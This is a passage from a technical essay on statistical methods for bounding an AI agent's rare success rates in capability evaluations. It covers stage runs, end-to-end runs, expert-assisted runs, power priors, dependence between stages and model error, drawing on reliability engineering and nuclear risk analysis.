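Evaluators often have a few end-to-end runs as well as stage runs. If the stage model holds, both kinds of data are evidence about the same product, and evaluators can combine them in one posterior.

An end-to-end success is easy to include because the agent must have passed every stage, so the evaluator adds one success to each stage's count. A failure is harder. If nobody knows which stage stopped the agent, there is no single count to change. Botts handles this case with an algorithm that Donald Rubin published in 1984:

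1. Draw a value of the product from the posterior based on the stage runs.
2. Simulate the end-to-end runs, using that value as the probability of success.
3. Keep the value if the simulated number of successes equals the observed number, and discard it otherwise.

The values that remain are a sample from the posterior given all the data. The method works because a value's chance of being kept is proportional to the probability that it would have produced the observed result. Botts stresses that the method involves no approximation, whereas many engineers first replace the product's distribution with a more convenient one. In the published version of the article, Botts adds that even Zoh and colleagues, who used specially chosen priors, needed complicated simulation methods at this step.

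An agent's transcript often shows where the agent got stuck, in which case the evaluator doesn't need the algorithm. A run that fails at stage 3 counts as a success at stages 1 and 2 and a failure at stage 3. Counting runs this way requires the agent to have the same success rates from the states it reaches itself as from the prepared starts, which is a stronger condition than the transport assumption.

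Suppose the forty-failure record comes with ten end-to-end failures. At a success rate of 1 in 20,736, ten failures are almost certain, so the algorithm keeps more than 99.9% of the draws. The posterior mean falls by half a percent and the credible limit by less than 1%. It would take hundreds or thousands of end-to-end failures to lower this limit noticeably. Ten end-to-end failures matter more for the some-success record, where the algorithm discards about 15% of the draws and the posterior mean falls from 1.7% to 1.5%.

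If one of ten end-to-end runs succeeded, the posterior mean would rise to about 1 in 1,800 and the credible limit to about 0.3%. Based on the forty stage failures, the chance of this result is about 10 in 20,736, or 1 in 2,000. The algorithm would therefore keep about one draw in 2,000, and would need about 20 million draws to keep 10,000.

That limit would be hard to defend. One success in ten runs alone gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.25% to 44.5%, almost all of it above the new credible limit. Hardly any value is consistent with both sets of data, but the combined posterior does not show this. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, describe the same fault in the beta model for a single component. In their example, the prior is worth eight tests with 75% of components working. The posterior mean is 75% if 12 of 16 new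 components work and 25% if none do, but the posterior is equally narrow in both cases, which gives what they call a false sense of certainty.

Walter and colleagues update a set of priors with a range of means and strengths, so the resulting interval widens when prior and data disagree. An evaluator can check for disagreement more directly by calculating, before combining the data, how probable the end-to-end result is under the stage posterior. A probability as low as 1 in 2,000 is a reason to keep the data separate and look for the cause, such as a route that skips a stage or a prepared start that is harder than the states the agent reaches itself. Until the evaluator finds the cause, the end-to-end interval is the better guide to the agent's success rate because it does not depend on the stage model.

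## Adding evidence from hints and expert help

When an agent keeps failing at a stage, an evaluator can give it a hint, or have an expert choose among its proposed actions, and see whether it then passes. If the agent fails even with help, it would probably have failed without it. If it succeeds, the evaluator learns that the stage is within reach, but not how often the agent would pass it alone. Phuong and colleagues quantify expert help, but their figure does not belong in a posterior for the success rate.

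### The expert's score in bits

Højmark and colleagues describe the DeepMind procedure as a sequence of fallbacks. The evaluator begins with end-to-end runs and, if none succeeds, measures the stages separately. If the agent cannot pass the stages either, the evaluator uses expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent writes N possible next actions, and software sorts them by the probability the language model gave to each. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that should make progress.

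Picking proposal number i takes log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. This follows from information theory, where naming an item with prior probability q takes −log₂ q bits, and the prior for position i here is 1/(i(i + 1)). These priors add up to 1 over all positions and fall as i grows, so a choice further down the list takes more bits. The evaluator converts a total of b bits back into a probability by computing 2⁻ᵇ, which equals the product of the priors.

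| Step | Proposal chosen | Bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | third | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | second | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| Whole run | | 7.2 | 1/144 |

If these were the steps of the third stage in the mixed record, an evaluator might be tempted to replace that stage's zero with 1/144. The plug-in estimate for the whole task would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 1/144 × 0.4, or 1 in 2,400 (about 0.04%). The credible limit from the stage runs alone was 2.6%.

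### Why the score cannot enter the posterior

A Bayesian update needs the probability of the observed data at every possible success rate, but the bit score is a single number with no interval. Højmark and colleagues averaged three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step. They excluded failed runs, which are the best evidence of inability, because a probability of zero would mean infinitely many bits.

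Even the first proposal on the list counts as one bit, which halves the score. An agent that makes no mistakes in twenty routine steps therefore still scores about 1 in a million for those steps.

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a rate from runs steered towards success. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply it to text from a small model. They weight each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure. Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N uses 1/(i(i + 1)) in place of this ratio. When almost any proposal would work, the expert changes little and the ratio should be near 1, but 1/(i(i + 1)) is at most 1/2. Computing the correct ratio would require the probability that the expert's procedure produces a given action, which nobody knows.

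A simplified expert gives an idea of the error. Suppose a share g of the agent's proposals would make progress, the list is in random order, and the expert reads on until one of them works. Alone, the agent would get through this step with probability g. The average factor is

g(1 − g + g ln g)/(1 − g)².

| Agent's own chance | Average factor from the score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% |
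| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

On average, the score is nearly right for hard steps but can be as low as half the correct value for easy ones. Most steps in a long task are easy, and the errors multiply. Sorting the list by probability changes these figures and can make the score too high. If only one proposal in sixteen works but it is at the top of the list, the step's factor is 50%, while the agent's own chance of success is about 6%.

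Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling as a better route, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Suppose eight unfinished runs each carry a weight of 1/8, and one looks promising. The evaluator continues four copies of that run, each with a weight of 1/32, and four random draws from the other seven, which share the remaining weight at 7/32 each. If one promising copy is the only run to finish the task, the estimate is 1/32, or 3.1%. If no run finishes, the estimate is still zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the promising runs are chosen, so an expert with poor judgement would make it noisier but would not shift its average. To use the method on agents, an evaluator would also have to copy the state of the computer at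 each branching point.

### Whether bits can be converted at all

Højmark and colleagues argue that no general conversion from bits to success rates exists. They compare an easy task with few bits to a hard task with many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", increases its total by one bit and leaves its success rate almost unchanged. After enough of these steps, the two tasks have about the same number of bits but very different success rates, so no conversion can be right for both.

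Their data contain such a pair. An agent built on GPT-3.5 solved a simple doubling exercise in 96% of end-to-end runs, where only the final answer counted, and its expert score was 0.004, or about 8 bits. The same agent solved "agent script" in 3% of end-to-end runs and scored 0.008, or about 7 bits. Any conversion in which more bits mean a lower success rate puts these two tasks in the wrong order. The doubling exercise has eight stages, and eight first choices add up to exactly 8 bits, so the minimum of one bit per stage may well account for its whole score.

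This suggests subtracting one bit per step. Trivial steps would then add no bits, and the doubling exercise would score close to 100%. The "hello world" argument does not rule out this correction, because it concerns only the total number of bits. But suppose an expert picks the first of 16 proposals at two different steps. At one step all 16 would have worked, and at the other only the first. The agent's own chance of success is about 100% at the first step and 6% at the second, but the expert picks the same position at both, so no formula based only on the chosen positions can be right for both.

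The missing information is how many proposals would have worked. If an expert marked each proposal as workable or not, every step would have a fraction, such as 3 out of 16. If the run then continued from a randomly chosen workable proposal, the product of the fractions would be a reasonable estimate of the success rate, with a failed run counting as zero. The estimate would still depend on the expert being right that the rejected proposals would fail, and agents sometimes recover from a bad step.

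### A model with two success rates

A simpler approach ignores the details of the help and records only whether each assisted run succeeded. Let θ be the agent's success rate at a stage without help and φ its success rate with help, and assume that help never hurts, so that φ is at least θ. If the agent passes x of n unaided runs and y of m assisted runs, the likelihood is proportional to

θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x) × φ^y (1 − φ)^(m−y), with θ ≤ φ.

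Suppose the agent fails ten unaided runs and ten assisted runs. The probability of this is (1 − θ)^10 × (1 − φ)^10. Since φ is at least θ, this probability cannot exceed (1 − θ)^20, the probability of twenty unaided failures. Assisted failures can therefore be counted as unaided ones, which lowers the upper confidence limit for the stage from 30.8% to 16.8%. In the mixed record, ten assisted failures at the third stage would lower the single-stage cap on the whole task by the same amount. Ten assisted failures at every stage of the forty-failure record would lower the joint limit from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 242,000.

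The "Robust CBC" task in *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, is a possible source of such failures. No model could carry out the exploit, even with guidance towards the right kind of attack. An evaluator can count each of these failures only for the model that produced it.

Assisted successes do not lower the limit. If φ is 100%, ten assisted successes are certain whatever the value of θ, so they exclude no value of θ and the limit stays at 30.8%. When assisted runs have mixed results, the evaluator can treat all twenty runs as unaided, because help can only have added successes. The following limits apply when there are no unaided successes.

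| Assisted successes in ten | Limit from all twenty runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% |
| 1 | 24.9% |
| 2 | 31.7% |

With two or more assisted successes, the evaluator would have done better to plan on using the unaided runs alone.

A Bayesian version needs a prior for both the unaided success rate θ and the assisted success rate φ. A flat prior over all pairs with θ ≤ φ favors low values of θ, exactly as if the agent had already failed one unaided run. After ten unaided failures, this prior gives an upper credible limit on θ of 26.5%, compared with 28.5% from a uniform prior on θ alone. Ten assisted failures would then lower the limit to 15.4%, whereas ten assisted successes would instead raise it to 28.5%.

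To lower the limit using assisted successes, the evaluator has to assume the help has some minimum effect. Suppose the agent passes three of ten assisted runs, which gives an upper limit of 65% for φ. If the help multiplies the odds of success by at least ten, the limit for θ is 16%. If it only doubles them, the limit is 48%, which is higher than the limit from ten unaided failures. Those three successes don't show how much the help contributed, so the evaluator would need evidence from other stages or agents, and an argument that the effect carries over.

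The two-rate model also discards information about expert help. If an expert rejects all 16 proposals at a decisive step, the model counts one failure. If the expert is right about every proposal, there were 16 failures, and counting them all over ten such runs would lower the upper limit from 30.8% to 2.3%.

### Misleading hints

A hint can lower an agent's chance of success if it steers the agent toward a route it cannot complete and away from one it might have found by itself. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six agents on simulated networks with no hints, with a map of the network, and with a map plus a list of vulnerable services. The map and list together raised the first-attempt success rate of the best agent, GPT-5.5, from 31.7% to 46.3%. But the map alone lowered the rate for three of the six agents, including GLM-5.1 (from 17.1% to 12.2%) and Kimi-2.6 (from 12.2% to 7.3%).

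These drops are weak evidence of harm, because the percentages correspond to counts out of 41 and each of the two agents lost only two successes. Kimi-2.6's average over three attempts was slightly better with the map. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that true information always helps.

Suppose the assumption is wrong and a bad hint makes success impossible. The ten assisted runs are then certain to fail, so they provide no information about θ, but the evaluator still reports a limit of 16.8% if the ten unaided runs also fail. An agent with an unaided success rate of 17% fails all ten unaided runs in 15.5% of repetitions, so the limit is too low about six times as often as it should be.

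An evaluator can get some protection by making the weaker assumption that help never reduces the success rate by more than half. Twenty failures then give a limit of 22%. Trying the hints beforehand on stages that the agent sometimes passes would also show whether they do serious harm.

### Discounting the assisted runs

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine a new trial with older ones that differ from it. One common method is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the older data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. The older data have no influence when a₀ is 0 and count in full when it is 1. In between, n₀ old observations count as roughly a₀n₀ new ones. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the power prior and several alternatives.

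The discounted likelihood of m assisted failures is (1 − θ)^(a₀m), so they count as a₀m unaided failures. The table applies this discount to the forty-failure record, with uniform priors and some assisted failures added at every stage. The second column gives the 97.5% credible limit for one stage, and the others give the posterior mean for the whole task.

| Discount a₀ | Stage limit, 10 assisted failures | Whole task, 10 per stage | Whole task, 90 per stage |
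|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.5% | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 20,736 |
| 0.25 | 23.9% | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 1 in 84,000 | 1 in 10.6 million |
| 1 | 16.1% | 1 in 234,000 | 1 in 108 million |

With ten assisted failures per stage, the discount changes the estimate for a single stage only moderately, but it changes the estimate for the product by a factor of 11. With ninety assisted failures per stage, it changes the product estimate by a factor of more than 5,000. The runs in each column are the same throughout, so the whole difference comes from the evaluator's choice of a₀.

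According to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026), analysts typically explore fixed values of a₀ in a sensitivity analysis. *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) tries values from 0.25 to 1 in a medical case and finds that the conclusion holds across that range. In an agent evaluation, the conclusion might well change with a₀.

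The discount a₀ can be estimated from the data, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that the data barely inform it. Even when two large data sets agree perfectly, a uniform prior on a₀ changes only slightly. Ten unaided and ten assisted failures raise the mean of a₀ only from 0.50 to 0.60. A small change is appropriate here, because two records of zero successes can come from very different success rates. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time alone and 10% of the time with help has about a one in three chance of failing all twenty attempts.

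Power priors also ignore the direction of the difference. Help usually raises the success rate, but a power prior only treats the assisted runs as less informative. Bias adjustment takes direction into account. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a version in which each study estimates the target quantity plus an internal bias, from flaws in the study, and an external bias, from addressing a slightly different question. For an assisted run, a faulty grader would cause internal bias and the help itself would cause external bias.

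Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, asked assessors to judge the likely size of each bias in eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women, and how uncertain they were about each judgment. Adjusting for these biases moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance.

For agents, uncertainty about how much the help mattered can be larger than the sampling uncertainty from the runs. Suppose an agent passes five of ten assisted runs, and assessors think the help multiplied its odds of success by about ten. The best estimate of its unaided success rate is 9%. With a normal approximation for the log odds, the upper 97.5% limit is 26% if the assessors are certain of the factor of ten. The limit rises to 33% if their standard deviation for the logarithm of the factor is 0.5, and to 50% if it is 1.

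### Choosing the method after seeing the results

When an evaluator tries fallback methods in sequence, the choice of each method depends on earlier results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that if someone chooses the counts or the acceptance rule after seeing responses, the combined procedure needs its own calibration. Each method's individual coverage does not carry over to the combined procedure.

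Suppose an evaluator makes ten unaided and ten assisted runs, computes one upper limit on the success rate from the unaided runs and another from all twenty, and reports the lower. Each limit on its own is too low in at most 2.5% of repetitions. But if the true rate is 31.8% and the help has no effect, the reported limit is too low in 3.9%. Splitting the permitted 2.5% equally between the two limits brings the error rate of the reported limit back to at most 2.5%, but makes each limit higher. After twenty failures, the limit from all runs is 19.7% instead of 16.8%.

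Selecting among hints does more damage. Suppose the evaluator tries five hints, with ten runs each, and counts only a set in which every run fails, arguing that the other hints revealed too much. If the agent's success rate is 17% with or without help, at least one of the five sets fails completely in 57% of repetitions. In almost 9% of repetitions, ten unaided runs also all fail, and combining them with the selected set gives an upper limit of 16.8%, which is below the true rate of 17%.

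Even the decision to count assisted runs has to be made before the runs take place. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that when a most powerful test exists for the new data, as it does for a one-sided test of a single success rate, no method of borrowing from already known data can increase power without also exceeding the permitted error rate. This holds even for methods that borrow less when the two data sets disagree.

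The two-rate model seems to contradict this, since ten assisted failures nearly halve the limit. But that reduction assumes that each repetition includes all twenty runs. If the evaluator plans all twenty in advance, an agent with a success rate of 17% fails them all in at most 2.4% of repetitions. If the ten assisted failures are already on record, only the ten unaided runs vary between repetitions, and the same agent fails all ten 15.5% of the time. An evaluator who decides to use old assisted failures therefore has no 97.5% guarantee, although the failures may still be reasonable evidence in a Bayesian analysis.

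### Published evaluations

No published AI evaluation appears to have combined unaided stage runs, assisted runs and end-to-end runs in a single posterior. Phuong and colleagues computed a posterior from the stage runs and a separate score for expert help. Højmark and colleagues compared both with end-to-end results but did not merge them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used only the unguided runs in their reanalysis. *Cybench* and *AgentCyberRange* report a separate success rate for each level of help. Murray and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence, but through judgement informed by benchmark results.

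## What dependence between stages and model error do to the limit

The confidence limit of 1 in 16,600 and the credible limit of 1 in 2,700 for the forty-failure record both rest on assumptions of independence. Three of these are easy to confuse:

- Independent runs: for any given stage success rates, knowing the result of one stage run does not help to predict another.
- Independent beliefs: an evaluator who learned that the agent was better than expected at one stage would not revise their opinion of the others.
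- No helpful link within an attempt: an agent that has just passed one stage is no more likely to pass the next than an agent that starts there.

Both limits assume that runs are independent and that success at one stage of an attempt does not make success at later stages more likely. Only the credible limit depends on the evaluator's prior beliefs. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

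### Faults that hit every run

Statistical models of agent tests, such as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, usually treat runs as independent once the success probability is given. A misconfigured server could break this assumption by making all forty stage runs fail together. If such a fault has a 1% chance, forty failures have probability

0.01 + 0.99 × [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10,

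and the joint confidence limit rises from 1 in 16,600 to about 1 in 10,200. If the chance is 2.5% or more, there is no limit at all. Even an agent that always succeeds would then fail all forty runs in at least 2.5% of repetitions, so the record would exclude nothing.

Evaluators can rule out most such faults by running a known solution through every stage on the same machines. If doubts about independence remain, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds that account for them in the case of failure-free software tests.

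### Beliefs that move together

With a uniform prior, ten failures at each stage give each success rate a posterior mean of 1/12. The credible limit of 1 in 2,700 comes from drawing the four rates independently, so a high draw at one stage is usually multiplied by low draws at the others. But an evaluator may think all four stages depend on the same skill, in which case an evaluator who has underestimated the agent at one stage has probably underestimated it at all of them.

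In the extreme case, the evaluator draws a single value θ and uses it for all four stages. Each stage's posterior stays exactly as it was, but the product is now θ⁴. Its mean is

(1 × 2 × 3 × 4)/(12 × 13 × 14 × 15) = 1/1,365,

about 15 times the independent value of 1/12⁴, or 1 in 20,736. The 97.5% limit is the single-stage limit of 28.5% raised to the fourth power, or about 1 in 150.

| Beliefs about the four stage rates | Posterior mean | 97.5% credible limit |
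|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 20,736 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Two pairs, each moving together | 1 in 6,084 | 1 in 720 |
| All four moving together | 1 in 1,365 | 1 in 150 |

No other form of dependence among these four posteriors gives a higher mean. Some would give a slightly higher limit, but none would raise it above about 1 in 74.

Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates it with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Engineers estimate both failure probabilities from the same data, so if one estimate is too low, the other is too. Treating the two estimates as independent understates the mean probability of system failure in this example by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50. Drawing one value in each round of the simulation and using it for both valves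 corrects the error. The NRC adds that the error is worse when the probabilities of more than two linked events are multiplied or when their distributions are wide. Both conditions hold for four stages with ten runs each.

Dependence also matters when experts estimate the stage probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods for combining the claims in a safety case often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

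### One rate for all stages

Linking the stages through pooled data can also lower the limit. Song and Kim, in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, explain that engineers pool data from similar components because highly reliable ones fail too rarely to study separately. Pooling correlates the estimates, but it also gives each one more data.

An evaluator who believes that one rate applies to all four stages should pool their runs. All forty failures are then evidence about that rate, and with a uniform prior its posterior mean is 1/42 instead of 1/12. The mean of θ⁴ falls to about 1 in 149,000 and the credible limit to about 1 in 18,200. Assuming that the stages share one rate therefore raises the limit 18-fold if each stage has its own ten-run posterior, but lowers it almost sevenfold if the runs are pooled.

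Only the pooled version strictly follows from Bayes' rule. To get four identical rates and a ten-run posterior after forty separate failures, an evaluator would need a prior proportional to (1 − θ)^(−30), which has infinite total weight. The 1 in 150 figure is better understood as a stress test for doubts that the runs cannot settle, such as a suspicion that all four prepared starts are too hard.

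Pooling is risky because stages usually differ. In the mixed record, it raises the posterior mean from 0.58% to 1.2% because successes elsewhere dilute the ten failures at the third stage. In the forty-failure record, it makes the agent look safer, and the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether the stages share a rate, since any set of low rates would probably produce the same forty failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* partly pools whole tasks by treating their success probabilities as draws from a common distribution. With only four stages, though, the evaluator's prior for the spread of that distribution would largely determine the result.

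### Causes that act throughout an attempt

The NRC warns engineers not to confuse correlated knowledge with common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once. Correcting for one does not correct for the other. For an agent, the counterpart of common-cause failure is a cause that affects its success at several stages of the same attempt.

In the extreme case, the hidden factor described earlier makes an agent pass every stage with probability r and fail every stage otherwise. The probability of passing two stages is then r, but multiplying the two stage probabilities gives r². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this agent to prove that a cap on the average success rate at each stage is not enough.

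A milder version is more realistic. Suppose an agent hits on a good plan in 10% of attempts and then passes each of four stages half the time. In the other 90% it passes each stage 1% of the time. If every stage run is a fresh attempt in which the agent makes a new plan, the measured rate at each stage is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%,

and the product of four such rates is about 1 in 82,500. But an agent that has passed the first stage probably has a good plan, so its chance at the second is 43%. It completes the whole task in 0.1 × 0.5⁴ of attempts, or about 1 in 160. The true rate is about 500 times the product.

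Nothing in the stage runs indicates this. In about 9% of repetitions, all forty runs fail and the evaluator reports a limit of 1 in 16,600, which is roughly a hundred times too low. More fresh runs would measure the 5.9% more precisely but would not reveal the link.

Nuclear analysts see the same pattern in human error. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) describes how operators who misunderstand the state of the plant can carry that misunderstanding from one action to the next, so that several safeguards fail for the same reason. Illness and repeated distractions can also cause several failures at once.

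### A limit under any dependence

The earlier limit of 8.8% from forty failures, or about 1 in 11, allows for links of any strength. It needs only one condition: from each prepared start, the agent must pass that stage at least as often as it completes the whole task unaided. For a total of N runs and a permitted error α, Bishop and Povyakalo also give a simpler approximation that is always slightly higher:

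ln(1/α)/N.

For forty runs, this gives a limit of 9.2%. The limit cannot go below 8.8% without a further assumption, because the all-or-nothing agent with r = 8.8% meets the condition and fails all forty runs 2.5% of the time. The reduction from 1 in 11 to 1 in 16,600 comes entirely from assuming that attempts contain no helpful links.

Unlike the product, this weak limit can allow for alternative routes. Bishop and Povyakalo look for the smallest total number of tests on any set of components whose joint failure brings down the system. For an agent, each such set is a route to the goal. Suppose the agent could replace stages 3 and 4 with a single shortcut, and also failed ten runs at the shortcut. That route has only thirty failures, so the limit rises to about 12%. If the evaluator has tested no stage of some route, there is no limit.

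Dependence between real stages is usually partial, and engineers have no agreed way to model it. An NRC report on earthquakes, which can damage several components at once, found that experts had long wanted a better method but had not agreed on what it should be.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, instead ask how sure the assessor is that the dependence is "not worse than independence". For an agent, suppose the four stage rates are each known to be 10%, and the evaluator is 98% sure that attempts contain no helpful link. If the evaluator is right, the agent completes the task at most once in 10,000 attempts. If not, it might complete the task as often as it passes one stage, 10% of the time. The overall probability is at most

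0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.21%,

or about 1 in 480. The 2% doubt accounts for almost all of it.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this argument about every small risk estimate. A calculation gives the probability of an event X on the condition that the argument A behind it is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

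P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. An estimate far below the chance that its argument is flawed therefore gives little information about how likely the event is. They argue that such a flaw probably made the estimate too low rather than too high, because when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

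"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Its example of a model failure is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. In the milestone method, the theory is elementary probability and anyone can check the arithmetic, so the main worry is the model. The model leaves something out if the agent can skip a stage or if a good plan helps the agent throughout an attempt.

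Suppose that, after seeing the forty-failure record, an evaluator gives the stage model a 2% chance of being wrong. The remaining unknown is how often the agent succeeds if it is wrong. If the alternative is the all-or-nothing agent, a uniform prior on r and forty failures give a mean of 1/42, or 2.4%. The combined estimate is

0.98/20,736 + 0.02/42 = 0.052%,

or about 1 in 1,900, eleven times the original 1 in 20,736. Other inputs give the following estimates.

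| Chance that the stage model is wrong | Success rate 1% if wrong | 2.4% if wrong | 10% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 17,200 | 1 in 13,900 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 2% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 490 |
| 10% | 1 in 960 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 100 |

The 97.5% credible limit is a poor measure of this kind of error. If the all-or-nothing model has a 2% chance of being right, the limit rises only from 1 in 2,700 to about 1 in 1,100, because most of the high values under that model lie in the top 2.5% of the distribution, above the limit. At a 5% chance, those values make up more than 2.5% of the distribution, and the limit jumps to about 1 in 60. An evaluator who worries about model error should also report the mean.

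The 2% also has to be the probability of the all-or-nothing model after the runs. Suppose the evaluator started with 2% on that model and 98% on independent uniform stage rates. Forty failures have a probability of 1 in 41 under the all-or-nothing model and 1 in 14,641 under independent rates, so the 2% becomes 88%. The increase comes from assuming that the rates are independent. If the evaluator had instead assumed one uniform rate shared by all stages, forty failures would be equally likely under both models and the probability would stay at 2%.

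### Using a guessed chance of error

The 2% is itself a guess, and so is the success rate if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are rarely available, and they offer indirect evidence, such as a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. For the milestone method, Højmark and colleagues found stage estimates that were too low even in a small set of tasks, which suggests that 2% is optimistic. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on judging extreme risks, argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. This applies to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but needing a guess does not make it more accurate.

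A reader can still work backwards from a claim to the largest chance of model error it allows. If the success rate is 2.4% when the model is wrong, the forty-failure record supports a mean below 1 in 100 as long as the chance of error is under 42%. For a mean below 1 in 1,000, the chance must be under 4%, and for 1 in 10,000, under about 0.2%. The reader then only has to judge whether the chance of error is below the threshold. Many people would accept that the stage model is more likely right than wrong, but few could defend the 99.8% confidence needed for the 1 in 10,000 claim.

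Very small results are suspect for the same reason. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40, and argues that this number is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong. The same objection applies to the joint limit for forty tiny stages, which is less than 1 in 10^42.

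Nuclear analysts sometimes set a floor on the joint probability of human errors. The NRC suggests that this probability, taken over all the human errors in one accident sequence, should not go below 1 in 100,000 without a detailed analysis of how the errors depend on each other. Presley and colleagues see why a floor is useful, since splitting an operator's work into too many steps can produce absurdly low products. But they warn that using floors can count the same cause twice. If two sequences each get a floor of 1 in 100,000 because an operator might have a heart attack, adding them doubles the risk from that one event. They note that the floor may originally have been meant to prompt a closer look, and an evaluator could use one that way for products of stage rates.

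A better response is to collect evidence that does not depend on the stage model. Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the risk left by flaws in the first, and end-to-end runs can provide one. If the stage model is right, a hundred end-to-end failures lower the posterior mean for the forty-failure record by only about 5%. But given the earlier forty failures, an all-or-nothing agent would fail all hundred runs only 29% of the time, so the probability of the all-or-nothing model falls from 2% to 0.6%. The expected success rate under that model also falls, from 1/42 to 1/142. Together these changes lower the combined estimate from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 11,400. A hundred more stage runs could not distinguish the all-or-nothing agent from one with the same success rate at every stage but independent outcomes.

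## Simulations and experiments that test the intervals

No evaluator can run an agent often enough to check directly whether a limit of 1 in 16,600 holds. In a simulation, a researcher instead picks the true rates, generates thousands of artificial records, applies a method to each one, and counts how often the limit falls on the correct side of the true value. This tests the statistical method but assumes that the stage model is correct. Testing the model requires real agents, whose true success rates are never known exactly.

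### Coverage in simulated systems

Most published simulations come from reliability engineering and concern lower limits for systems whose parts seldom fail. *Incorporation of Asymptotic Normality Properties of the Binomial Distribution* (Rice, 1979) includes one that resembles an agent task. An air-to-ground missile must pass eight stages, from release to detonation, with success rates between 75% and 95% and an overall rate of 42%. Rice simulated 100 tests of each stage, drew a rate for each stage from a normal distribution centered on the observed fraction, and multiplied the draws. The 10th percentile of 999 such products was the 90% lower limit. Over 1,000 repetitions, 91.3% of these limits did not exceed the true overall rate.

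The limits did slightly worse for two systems with redundant parts. An 80% limit was correct in 75% of repetitions for one system, and a 90% limit was correct in 87.8% for the other. These percentages have standard errors of about one point, so the first shortfall is certainly real and the second probably is.

Coverage gets much worse when some components never fail in testing. Leemis compared nine methods on the three-component system described earlier, at a nominal coverage of 95%. The table gives results for four of them. For a component that never failed, the third method adds one artificial failure, and the fourth replaces resampling with draws from a posterior based on a uniform prior.

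| Reliability of each component | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some component never fails | 0.8% | 13.6% | 47.9% | 97.1% |
| Coverage: bootstrap | 94.6% | 91.2% | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| Coverage: normal approximation | 94.9% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 73.0% |
| Coverage: bootstrap with added failure | 94.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage: bootstrap with uniform prior | 94.8% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |

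At 80% reliability, the choice of method hardly matters. At 99%, two methods give limits that are too high in more than a quarter of repetitions, and two others give limits so low that they are never wrong. None of the nine methods has close to 95% coverage at this level.

Leemis then searched for a better prior, using a single component with 23 tests. For each true reliability between 91% and 99%, only a narrow band of beta priors gave the right coverage, and no single prior worked for all of them. As a compromise, Leemis suggested choosing the prior based on a rough estimate from someone familiar with the component. With a prior chosen for a reliability of 97%, coverage for the three-component system was acceptable up to that value. An evaluator using this method on an agent would need a rough idea of the stage success rate in advance.

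The uniform prior is safe in this table only because engineers want a lower limit. It pulls down the estimates for near-perfect components, which makes a lower limit conservative. For an agent that passes most stages easily, it also makes an upper limit too low.

### Simulations closer to the agent problem

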